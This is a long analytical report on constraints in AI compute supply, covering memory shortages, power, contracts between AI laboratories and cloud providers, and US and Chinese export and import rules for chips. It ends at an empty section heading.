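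Chip designers have responded by using less memory. According to TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026), Nvidia halved the conventional memory on the main module of its next generation, Vera Rubin, and has been considering HBM stacks of eight layers instead of twelve for the chip after that, Rubin Ultra. TrendForce expects HBM shipments, measured in bits, to grow by 50% to 60% in 2027 but still not keep up with demand.

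Thinner memory stacks would let Nvidia make more chips from the same amount of DRAM. If every AI chip used stacks of eight layers instead of twelve, with the same capacity per layer, the same DRAM would fill 50% more stacks. The number of chips could then grow 2.3- to 2.4-fold in 2027 instead of 1.5- to 1.6-fold. But designers can thin the stacks only once or twice, and each chip would then hold less of a large model or handle fewer long tasks at a time. The usual statistics, which count compute in H100-equivalents, don't account for memory, so they could show nearly normal growth while the shortage reduced what each chip can do.

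### Demand for tokens and the capacity to serve it

High memory prices would matter less if the chips already installed could meet demand for years. Epoch AI tested this in May 2026 by comparing the number of tokens the world's chips could produce with the number customers might want. Its supply estimate covered all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch modelled how long these chips take to process a request and generate an answer with Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters, and adjusted the results to match 111 real test runs.

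The chips could generate about 20 billion tokens a second if each request contained 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million if each contained 128,000, as a long coding task might. Epoch AI puts demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. It estimates that capacity grows 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold, so demand nearly triples relative to capacity each year.

If those rates hold, when shortages begin depends heavily on the demand estimate and the length of requests. Under the high estimate, capacity is already too low for the longest requests and runs out for short ones after about 18 months. Under the low estimate, capacity runs out after about ten months for long requests and more than four years for short ones.

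The tenfold growth is also weaker evidence of scarcity than it seems. It measures tokens that Google and other providers processed, so they must have had enough capacity for them. Some of the growth probably came from smaller models, which need much less hardware per token, and Epoch AI says it does not know the mix of small and large models. A more direct sign of scarcity is that Anthropic has cut usage limits at peak hours and encouraged customers to work at other times.

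The technology analyst Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, calls the crunch of early 2026 "transitory". Evans thinks sudden demand from one use, software development, caused it, and that a trillion dollars or more of data-centre spending will eventually add supply. But that spending first increases orders for memory, and memory makers are already short of production capacity.

### How soon high prices will bring more memory

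High profits give memory makers a strong incentive to expand. Samsung's operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly nine times what it had been a year earlier (Xinhua, *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand*, 2026). SK Hynix's operating profit was about 80% of its revenue. It plans to invest at least 40 trillion won ($30 billion) in capacity this year, up from about 30 trillion in 2025 (Ganglani, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, 2026).

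New factories will take time to increase supply. Micron is investing nearly $10 billion in a DRAM plant in Japan that will not ship chips until the second half of 2028. The company plans to spend about $25 billion in the first half of its 2027 financial year and more in the second. Most of the increase will go into buildings, which it has to finish before it can install equipment. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026), a Chinese account of SK Hynix's October earnings call, quotes the company's managers as saying that more factories do not equal more supply. SK Hynix says newer kinds of memory need more production steps for the same number of bits, so investment adds less output than it used to.

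Producers' decisions to limit expansion also contributed to the shortage. In November 2025 Samsung told investors that it would put long-term profitability ahead of rapid expansion to reduce the risk of oversupply (TrendForce, 2025). IDC (2026), another market research firm, lists deliberate restraint among the causes of the shortage. If one producer starts to expand aggressively, the others can quickly abandon restraint too, but they would still need years to build the factories.

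As prices have risen, the companies have pushed back their forecasts of when the shortage will end. In October 2025 SK Hynix expected HBM to stay tight through 2027, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix* (2025). By July 2026 its chief executive predicted that 2027 would be the worst year and that the wider memory shortage would last until 2030, according to Roach's *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage* (2026). The company repeated the 2030 date in October.

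Samsung said in July that the shortage would be worse in 2027 than in 2026 and persist through 2028, according to Chen (2026), in *Samsung*. At its October earnings call, the company said that it had sold all its HBM for 2027 and still expected tight supply in 2028. Its reasons include the time needed to build and equip factories and the larger chips that future HBM will require, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상*. Micron's chief executive went further on 30 September, saying that he could not see when supply and demand would balance again.

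TrendForce's own forecasts do not extend as far. *Agentic AI Drives Structural Expansion in Memory Demand*, from May 2026, said only that the deficit was unlikely to end in the short term. In August, TrendForce expected DRAM supply to stay tight and HBM suppliers to keep their pricing power throughout 2027. But TechSpot reports that TrendForce expects the supply of NAND flash, the storage memory in solid-state drives, to grow faster than demand in 2027 and the NAND shortage to ease in the second half of the year.

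The Beijing consultancy Sigmaintell disagrees even about 2027. It expects new DRAM capacity to narrow the gap significantly that year and sees a possible downturn in 2029, according to Chiang (2026), in *Sigmaintell*. Wang (2026) reports in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* that investors' fear of oversupply stalled a rally in memory shares, and by late October SK Hynix's shares were down just over half from their mid-year peak.

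Memory makers know their order books better than anyone, but they also gain when customers fear a long shortage, because they are selling contracts that run for about five years. In late 2025, Samsung did not want to commit volumes to particular customers while prices were rising fast. By July 2026, it was moving 60% to 70% of its capacity into binding multi-year agreements. Samsung would have less reason to do this if it were certain that prices would keep rising, although such contracts also make it safer to invest in new factories.

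Customers are nevertheless backing these forecasts with money. According to *美光电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese report on Micron's September earnings call, Micron has signed 26 long-term agreements, some running to 2031, and customers have committed $32 billion under them, mostly in cash deposits. These deposits support the case for a long shortage but weaken the lead-time argument, because Epoch AI assumed that investors would wait for returns before paying for the next expansion, and some of the largest buyers are now paying years ahead.

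Planners can reasonably treat tight memory supply in 2027 as likely, since TrendForce, as well as the companies that sell memory, expects it. Supply could plausibly still be tight in 2028 because few new plants will be producing much by then. The forecast of tight supply to 2030 comes mainly from SK Hynix and assumes that AI companies keep raising their spending until the end of the decade.

### Power and places to build

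Even with enough memory, a lack of electricity could limit growth in compute. The International Energy Agency (IEA) projected in its November 2026 *World Energy Outlook* that data centres' electricity use would double to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, according to a report by Asianet Newsable. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase. The projection is based on governments' stated policies. The IEA says slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging are limiting growth. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more electricity than the local grids can support.

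This outlook is hard to reconcile with the lithography estimate. A thousand terawatt-hours a year is an average draw of 114 gigawatts across all the world's data centres, including those not used for AI. Europe 2031 expects 370 gigawatts of capacity for AI alone a year later. Even if that capacity averaged half load, it would use about 1,600 terawatt-hours a year. If the IEA is right, limited electricity or weaker demand will slow growth in compute well before lithography machines run short. Memory prices might then fall early, because companies would not buy memory for data centres they could not open.

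For the next year, memory looks tighter than power, at least for the largest companies. 董 reports that SK Hynix's finance chief expects the power capacity secured by cloud companies to more than double in 2027. TrendForce expects HBM shipments to grow by less, 50% to 60%. But secured power may not be available yet. Epoch AI says large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. Meta expects to complete Hyperion, a data centre of more than 1.5 gigawatts, in 2029 or 2030, four to five years after starting. The developer Crusoe planned to bring 1.2 gigawatts into service at Abilene, Texas, in two years.

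Local opposition is lengthening some of these timetables. On 3 November 2026, American voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres in 10 states, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly every one. Political Wire and Capital B list Harwood, North Dakota, as the industry's only win and cite worries about electricity bills, water and air pollution.

A local ban usually moves a project rather than ending it, but the developer then has to find new land and reapply for permits and a grid connection. A company that loses its site after a year of preparation may therefore open a year late. The effect on national supply would be much larger if similar bans spread to the few areas that still have spare grid capacity, because developers would then have no sites where they could build quickly.

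### Sudden interruptions

These limits work gradually, so buyers have time to respond by redesigning chips or signing contracts early. A sudden interruption would leave them no time. A war over Taiwan or a blockade of the island could immediately stop TSMC's deliveries of AI processors. Taiwan and South Korea, where Samsung and SK Hynix make most of their memory, also import nearly all of their fuel. Chip factories need a steady supply of materials such as helium, much of which comes from a few countries.

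How long the interruption lasts matters more than how suddenly it begins. The table compares a gradual slowdown in sales with two interruptions, continuing the earlier example of a stock of 100 units, 60 of them new in the past year.

| Case | Stock after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year | 250 | 625 | 1,563 |
| Gradual slowdown: sales grow 1.5-fold a year | 190 | 325 | 528 |
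| A quarter of the first year's sales lost, then back to trend | 213 | 588 | 1,525 |
| No sales for a year, then a restart at last year's level with 2.5-fold growth | 100 | 160 | 310 |

After three years, the short interruption has reduced the world's compute by only about 2%, whereas the gradual slowdown has reduced it by two-thirds. A fuel shortage that closed factories for a few months could bankrupt a company that was waiting for chips, but it would hardly change how much compute the world had in 2030. A year without production would be worse than the slowdown throughout the three years. If a war destroyed the factories, recovery would take longer still, because a new leading-edge plant takes four to five years even when its builders can get the equipment and staff.

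Prices would also behave differently than in a gradual shortage, when memory and AI chips become more expensive together. If TSMC stopped production while Korean factories kept running, memory makers would have HBM but no processors to attach it to, so HBM prices could collapse while the rent for existing AI chips rose sharply. A long-term memory contract would give a company little protection. A company that already had chips running could keep using them but would struggle to replace any that failed.

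## The case that ownership and contracts will decide which firms get compute

In a shortage, some buyers lose a larger share of their compute than others. Suppose that owners and holders of long contracts have a claim on 80 of every 100 chips due this year, and factories deliver only 90. If the holders get their 80, everyone else gets 10 instead of 20, so a 10% shortfall halves their supply. They can bid against each other for those 10, but they can't get any of the other 80 unless a holder chooses to sell. On this view, a firm's access depends largely on what it owned or signed before the shortage began.

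### What the largest laboratories spend and owe

Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. The company has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, which Epoch AI puts at roughly triple its 2025 budget.

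Their obligations for later years are much larger. On 2 November 2026, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic disclosed about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). That total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*). Anthropic would take 22 years to spend $895 billion at its third-quarter rate, or about two and a half years if its spending kept quadrupling every year.

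Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a count that put OpenAI's compute deals at about $750 billion in September. Such totals depend on which options, leases and conditional deals the analyst includes, so they are a poor basis for ranking the two companies.

### Long contracts, deposits and short-term rentals

In April 2026 Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on up to 5 gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). A contract like this can settle who gets the chips before anyone has made them. The cloud company uses the promised payments to raise money for the building, power connection and hardware, and the data centre has a customer before it opens. OpenAI also reportedly rents most of its compute on long contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

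Buyers can strengthen their claim on supply by paying in advance. By September 2026, Micron's customers had done this with deposits on long-term memory contracts. Few start-ups could tie up cash for years this way.

Firms that reserve too little compute have to get the rest at short notice. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, about half of its compute spending for the quarter. It said this compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity on multi-year contracts. If it cost 13% more, the extra cost would account for the entire loss.

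Anthropic also blamed a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so the short-term contracts reduced its margin but did not make the underlying business unprofitable. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's adjusted operating margin, which excludes share-based pay and the donation charge, fell from 19% to 15%.

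Smaller customers face a similar gap. Sochat and Milroy (2025) report in *Possible Futures for Cloud Cost Models* that Amazon's cloud charged $31 an hour for a machine with eight H100s if customers reserved it in advance, and $55 to $92 on demand, about 1.7 to 2.9 times as much.

Two hypothetical companies show how a price change affects the two kinds of buyer. Each uses a million chip-hours a month. For each chip-hour, it charges customers $4.00 for the work done and has $1.00 in other costs. One company has a contract at a fixed $2.20 an hour, slightly above the market price when it signed. The other pays the market price each month.

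| Market price per chip-hour | Monthly profit, fixed contract | Monthly profit, buying month by month |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 (at signing) | $0.8 million | $1.0 million |
| $3.50 (shortage) | $0.8 million | −$0.5 million |
| $1.00 (glut) | $0.8 million | $2.0 million |

The table assumes that neither company changes its prices. In a glut, cheaper compute would probably set off a price war. If both companies had to cut their prices by $1.00, to $3.00, the monthly buyer would still earn $1.0 million, but the company with the contract would lose $0.2 million. In a shortage, both might be able to charge more, and the contract holder would keep all of the increase. The difference between their profits is always the market price of compute minus $2.20, multiplied by the hours used, but selling prices determine whether the disadvantaged company merely earns less or goes out of business.

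When capacity runs short, the monthly buyer may also be unable to get its million hours at any price, a risk the table leaves out. *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, 2026) describes conversations with leading laboratories that feared they had reserved too little compute. Some had underestimated demand, and others had failed to secure the power, chips or data-centre leases they now needed.

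### Designing chips in-house

Google and Amazon have a stronger claim to compute than a contract can give, because they design some of their own AI chips. According to Epoch AI, Google owned more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs. Amazon's equivalent is Trainium, the chip behind its April agreement with Anthropic. Amazon's chip business had annualised revenue of more than $20 billion in 2026, according to Stocktwits' *GOOGL Stock Leans On TPU Strength Amid Shaky 2026*.

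A company that designs its own chips avoids most of the profit margin that Nvidia would charge. Peddie's *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling* puts the full cost of owning a TPU server 44% below that of a comparable Nvidia server. The company also decides how many chips go to its own researchers, products and cloud customers. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* reports that Google projects 4.3 million TPU shipments in 2026. Anthropic has access to up to a million TPUs that year, which would equal nearly a quarter of the projected shipments if it takes them all.

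Google and Amazon design their own AI chips but do not manufacture them, so a shortage of memory or advanced packaging would limit them too. They could still choose which of their customers had to wait.

### Suppliers that finance their customers

Suppliers can also help a favoured customer pay for compute. Under the April agreement, Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic, with an option to invest up to $20 billion more. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that Amazon has also given Anthropic a credit facility whose limit rises in stages as Amazon delivers compute.

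Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, uses its credit rating to help Anthropic get compute without lending it cash. A company set up for the purpose borrows up to $34.5 billion from investors, buys more than a gigawatt of TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the debt. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the systems, and it covers most of any remaining shortfall on $30 billion of the debt.

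The largest tranche with Broadcom's support, $24 billion, pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without it pays 8.5%. On $24 billion, that difference comes to $660 million a year. Broadcom's support accounts for only part of the difference, because the holders of the 8.5% debt are also repaid last.

Google supports the data-centre side of the same project. Developers have borrowed about $15.2 billion for five sites, which the cloud company Fluidstack will rent on Anthropic's behalf, and Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to constrain the leading laboratories soon, since Anthropic announced this programme when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. But a laboratory without such a backer would have to borrow on terms closer to the 8.5%, if it could borrow at all. Anthropic's access to finance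 is therefore also evidence that a relationship with a supplier matters.

### Renting from competitors

Anthropic owes at least $269 billion to Amazon, Google and Microsoft for compute, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). All three also develop AI models. Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn about its plans from its orders, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

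In economics, foreclosure means withholding something a competitor needs, or supplying it on worse terms, to win the competitor's customers. It is profitable only if enough customers switch. Suppose a cloud company rents a chip to a rival laboratory for $2.50 an hour, and the laboratory earns $5.00 an hour from it. That ratio is close to Anthropic's in the second quarter of 2026, when it earned about two dollars for every dollar it spent on compute. If the cloud company takes the chip back and the laboratory cannot replace it, the cloud company loses $2.50 an hour in rent, and customers paying the laboratory $5.00 an hour lose their service. The cloud company therefore gains only if more than half of that business moves to its own model.

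If a cloud company owns part of a rival laboratory, it must win more of the laboratory's business before cutting off its compute becomes profitable. With a 15% stake, the cloud company would also lose 15% of the laboratory's $2.50 margin, so about 58% of the business would have to move. Amazon and Google both hold stakes in Anthropic and resell its models, which gives them reasons to keep it supplied. If the laboratory can rent compute elsewhere, few of its customers will leave, and the cloud company will lose the rent while gaining little business.

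A shortage changes this calculation, because the cloud company is probably turning away customers of its own. It can earn $5.00 an hour by using the chip to serve them, even if none of the rival's customers switch. A supplier can therefore have good reason to cut off a competitor even if it doesn't intend to harm it, and the competitor is protected only by the delivery terms in its contract.

A firm can also damage competitors by raising their costs. Suppose a laboratory reserves 10,000 chips it does not need, and this pushes the market price from $2.50 to $2.80 an hour. Over 8,000 hours, the idle chips cost the laboratory $224 million, while a rival that rents 100,000 chips month by month pays an extra $240 million. Because the laboratory spends almost as much as its rival loses, the reservation makes sense only if it then wins a lot of the rival's business. But if the laboratory can use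 or sublet the chips, it loses little money. Large reservations for ordinary use also push up prices, so outsiders cannot tell from the size of a purchase whether the buyer meant to hurt anyone.

Marciniak (2026) notes in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that the European Commission's 2024 analysis of generative AI considered access to key inputs, partnerships and cloud services as possible sources of market power.

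### Who is last in line

Universities are at a disadvantage in a market that rewards long commitments. A research group might need a large cluster for a few days a month and pay for it from a one-time grant, but cloud companies' reserved contracts typically run for one or three years. Without a reserved contract, the group usually has to ask for a quota, and Sochat and Milroy point out that even an approved quota does not guarantee machines. In one performance study, researchers ran up a $4,000 bill while waiting for machines that never became available. Sochat and Milroy also suspect that cloud companies rank customers by how much they spend, although the companies do not publish their rules.

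Researchers who cannot pay for compute often rely on credits donated by cloud companies. Marciniak warns that these credits may steer them towards topics that suit the donor's platform, and that they leave researchers dependent on firms whose claims they should be checking. Some countries have public computing programmes as an alternative.

Start-ups that build on someone else's model usually experience the shortage as usage limits. Those that need their own chips are like the monthly buyer in the table, unless an investor or a cloud company vouches for them. They also compete with much larger customers for space at smaller cloud companies. Epoch AI lists Microsoft as the user of CoreWeave's Helios data centre in Texas and of a site in Portugal run by Nscale, another specialised cloud company. If Microsoft has reserved most of those sites, a start-up looking for a few hundred chips gains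 little from their independent ownership.

How a reseller fares depends on how well its supply contracts match its customer contracts. A reseller that has locked in both its supply and its customers, as Fluidstack has with Google's support, is fairly safe. One that rents chips at the market price but has promised customers a fixed price will lose money in a shortage, when demand for its services is strongest.

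Even the largest AI labs run short of compute and have to choose between their products. OpenAI shut down Sora, its video generator, in spring 2026 to free compute for other work. Albergotti thinks such pressure could be healthy because it makes companies concentrate on their best ideas. But customers who relied on Sora lost it, and a contract for chips could not have helped them.

### How late buyers can still get in

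Anthropic's history is the best argument against this view. According to Epoch AI, it almost certainly had much less compute than OpenAI in 2025. In December 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that some competitors had taken on too much risk. Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* reports that OpenAI later told investors its lead in compute was a competitive advantage. Yet between May and October 2026, Anthropic signed deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029. Epoch AI now lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that SpaceX's AI division owns and that was once among the largest in the world. A competitor with spare chips was willing to rent them to a late buyer, and Anthropic could use them within months.

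Anthropic's first contract with SpaceX was for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side could leave with 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. So only about $3.75 billion in payments was certain at any time, and if SpaceX wanted the chips back, Anthropic would have three months to replace them. Few other late buyers have Anthropic's revenue growth or wealthy investors.

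More suppliers are also entering the market. Google began delivering TPU systems to customers' own data centres in the second quarter of 2026, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker*. Forecasts of TPU numbers differ widely. The Next Web gives Google's projections as 10 million in 2027 and more than 35 million in 2028, whereas Peddie gives 5 million and 7 million, the same figures that Morgan Stanley published in December 2025. If each chip were as fast as the current TPUv7, the lower 2027 forecast would equal roughly 12 million H100s and the higher one roughly 23 million. Buyers worldwide had acquired 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028* leaves open whether Google will rent out most of this capacity or keep it for its own services.

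Microsoft is trying to attract outside customers to its Maia chips, and Meta plans mass deployment of its most advanced MTIA chip in late 2027, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google's TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. Competing designs weaken any one supplier's hold over its customers, but only customers that can move their work between chips benefit. Anthropic can run its models on Trainium, TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD chips, but says the software for this took years of heavy investment. As long as all these designs draw on the same supply of memory, a wider choice of chips does not mean many more of them.

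The leading laboratories are also far from having bought all the available compute. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, around 11% of the compute then in operation. Its compute has been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If both rates lasted, OpenAI's share would reach only about 19% after two more years. Much of the compute OpenAI doesn't have runs advertising systems and other services at the hyperscalers, which could rent out more of it if the price were high enough.

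Ownership and contracts matter most during the one to three years it takes to build a large data centre. With more time, a firm with enough money or a strong enough backer can have capacity built for it. A university or a small start-up has neither, so more time does not help it much unless the market price of compute falls.

### The danger of committing too much

Long contracts protect a buyer against a shortage but leave it vulnerable to a glut or a loss of customers. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic must pay for much of its reserved capacity whether it uses it or not, while many of its customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use. In June it had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract,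 but in October it disclosed at least $475 billion of commitments to cloud companies.

In the earlier example, if customers halved their use, the company with the fixed contract would still owe $2.2 million a month for chips and would lose $0.7 million a month. The monthly buyer would pay $2.00 an hour for half as many hours and make $0.5 million.

Better hardware can also make a long lease expensive, even without a glut. If each year's new chips do 1.5 times as much work per dollar as the previous year's and sellers pass on the gain, a company in the last year of a five-year lease could pay at least five times as much per calculation as a competitor with new chips. In a shortage, sellers would keep more of that gain, and the old lease would be a much better deal.

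Anthropic is expanding this kind of commitment. Through Anthropic Direct, it leases dedicated data centres and chips from partners, and it expects these leases to replace its expensive short-term rentals. At the end of September, it had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit. That would pay for more than three and a half years of compute at its third-quarter rate of spending, but it is only about a sixth of what Anthropic has committed to pay.

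## The case that governments will decide which countries get compute

Buyers can compete for compute with money and contracts only if governments allow them to buy it. By April 2026, Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million of Nvidia's H200 chips, but by mid-November they had probably received fewer than 100,000. The companies could pay and Nvidia wanted to sell, but every shipment needed permission from both the American and Chinese governments.

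Governments use export controls to limit the sale of chips, chipmaking tools or computing services abroad. The United States has the most power over sales of AI chips, because American companies design nearly all of the best ones and US rules also cover the chips that TSMC makes for them in Taiwan. American controls have covered advanced AI chips bound for China since October 2022.

### Nine scenarios for chip sales to China

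In October 2025, the Trump administration was considering letting Nvidia sell its B30A chip to China. The B30A was reportedly half of a B300, then Nvidia's best chip, at about half the price. A buyer could match a cluster of B300s by linking twice as many B30As, at about 20% higher cost. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that opposed the sale, calculated how the sale would change the ratio of American to Chinese compute.

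IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) counts chips in B300-equivalents, each worth about 3.8 H100s. It assumes that American companies will produce 6.89 million of these in 2026 and Chinese companies 167,000. Of the American chips that do not go to China, 75% stay in the United States and 25% go to its partners. If China gets a share *s* of planned American production, and factories make extra chips to supply it, the ratio is

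*R* = (0.75 × 6.89) ÷ (0.167 + 6.89*s*)

If factories cannot make extra chips, China's purchases reduce everyone else's supply, so the numerator must be multiplied by (1 − *s*).

Under a full ban with no smuggling, the United States gets 75% of the 6.89 million American chips, or 5.17 million, and China has only its own 0.167 million, a ratio of 31 to 1. If supply stays fixed and China buys 45% of it, China gets 3.10 million American chips and has 3.27 million chips in all. The United States gets 75% of the remaining 3.79 million, or 2.84 million. China then has about 1.15 times as many chips as the United States.

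Supply elasticity affects only the American total in this calculation. If factories can make the extra 45%, China still has 3.27 million, and the United States keeps its 5.17 million and stays ahead by 1.6 to 1.

| IFP scenario for 2026 | Share of planned US chips going to China | US lead if production expands | US lead if supply is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, no smuggling | 0% | 31 | 31 |
| Ban, with smuggling | 4% | 11.7 | 11.2 |
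| Conservative B30A sales | 16% | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Baseline B30A sales | 28% | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Aggressive sales by all US chip companies | 45% | 1.6 | 0.9 (China leads) |

The 16% is based on China's 26% share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. Nvidia makes about 63% of American AI compute, and 26% of that is 16% of the total. In the baseline scenario, China stockpiles 45% of Nvidia's output, much as it stockpiled foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024. For the aggressive scenario with expanding production, IFP's text gives China's share of planned chips as 31%, but IFP's ratio of 1.6 requires 45%. The 31% is China's share of the total after production expands (45 ÷ 145).

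Because China makes so few chips itself, the first few imports change the ratio of American to Chinese compute the most. Smuggling 4% of American output to China cuts the American lead from 31 times to under 12 times, and at that volume it hardly matters how much production can expand to meet demand. If 45% of output goes to China, which country is ahead depends on how much production can expand. The memory shortage makes the fixed-supply column more realistic for 2026.

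These ratios cover a single year's production. The American lead in total installed compute is smaller, roughly 10 to 1 by common estimates, so even the aggressive scenario would not have put China ahead overall by the end of 2026.

### What the two governments allowed

President Trump refused to let Nvidia sell China the B30A but announced in December 2025 that it could sell the H200, an older chip. The H200 has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than Huawei's best chip of 2025. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimated that unlimited H200 sales would shrink the American lead over China in computing power produced in 2026 from 21–49 times to 1.2–6.7 times. Part of each range comes from uncertainty about how much developers will use 4-bit arithmetic, which would widen the lead because the newer American chips can do it and the H200 cannot.

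Rules issued in January 2026 let Chinese customers buy up to half as many H200s as Nvidia sold in the United States. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026), a guest commentary, calculates that this limit could have allowed sales of up to two million chips. The US government approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The chips had to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan so that the government could collect a 25% tariff.

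Nvidia had shipped its first H200s to China by late August. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips there in the quarter ending 25 October and then stopped. At $25,000 to $40,000 each, that would be 60,000 to 96,000 chips, consistent with reports that several large companies received about 10,000 apiece. Nvidia has not explained why it stopped or whether it will resume. Its sales forecast leaves out China, but so did its August forecast.

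Beijing blocked many more chips than it let in. Sources told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in early November because China would not approve large-scale imports (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). At the same prices, those chips would be worth at least $15 billion, so either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sales or the 600,000 figure is too high. If the figure is right, the idle chips had nearly as much processing power as all the chips IFP expected Chinese chipmakers to produce in 2026.

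The following table puts H200 sales into IFP's formula. It assumes that China also smuggles 4% of planned American output and that the H200s do not displace other chips.

| H200s reaching China in 2026 | US lead in 2026 production |
|---|---|
| None | 11.7 |
| 100,000 (close to actual sales by October) | 11.0 |
| 700,000 (if the chips in Hong Kong enter too) | 8.2 |
| 2 million (the most the January rules might allow) | 5.3 |

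The year was therefore much closer to IFP's scenario of a ban with smuggling than to any of its export scenarios, even though Washington had approved exports. In *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, Phillips-Robins (2025) had predicted that sales would be "a trickle, not a flood", and argued that the number of chips mattered more than the chip model. He expected slow American licensing to be the main reason for low sales, although he also foresaw that Beijing would protect demand for Huawei's chips.

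IFP had expected any Chinese restrictions to be short-lived or limited, because China could not meet its own demand. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire called China's earlier refusal of a weaker Nvidia chip "almost certainly a negotiating tactic". China may still be holding out for better chips, but it has now also restricted imports of a chip that outperforms any made by Chinese companies. Scenarios therefore need separate assumptions about US export controls and Chinese import restrictions.

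### Compute rented in other countries

IFP's scenarios also leave out the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. American export controls had long stopped these companies from buying the best chips, but not from using those chips over the internet in countries such as Malaysia.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up each source of supply and estimates that China has 2.8 million H100-equivalents of compute. About 0.90 million came from Chinese chipmakers, 0.46 million from legal imports and 0.45 million from smuggling. The largest part, 1.03 million, is rented abroad, much of it in a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance. This figure is also the least certain, with a range of 0.6 to 1.8 million.

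On 19 November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) brought in a rule that it says is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also applies to chips already abroad if their owner later starts serving such customers.

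The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, so Chinese customers would have to spread 100,000 H100s over more than 130 unconnected sites to rent them without a licence.

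Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". If they all stopped serving those companies and ChinaTalk's central estimates are right, China would lose over a third of the compute it can use. Some may keep their Chinese customers and give up American chips, but they would then struggle to replace or expand their hardware. The outcome also depends on how many licences BIS grants.

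The rule also affects the host countries. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences for advanced chips, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one. The rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have sorted every country into tiers with different access to chips.

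### Denial, sales or a target ratio

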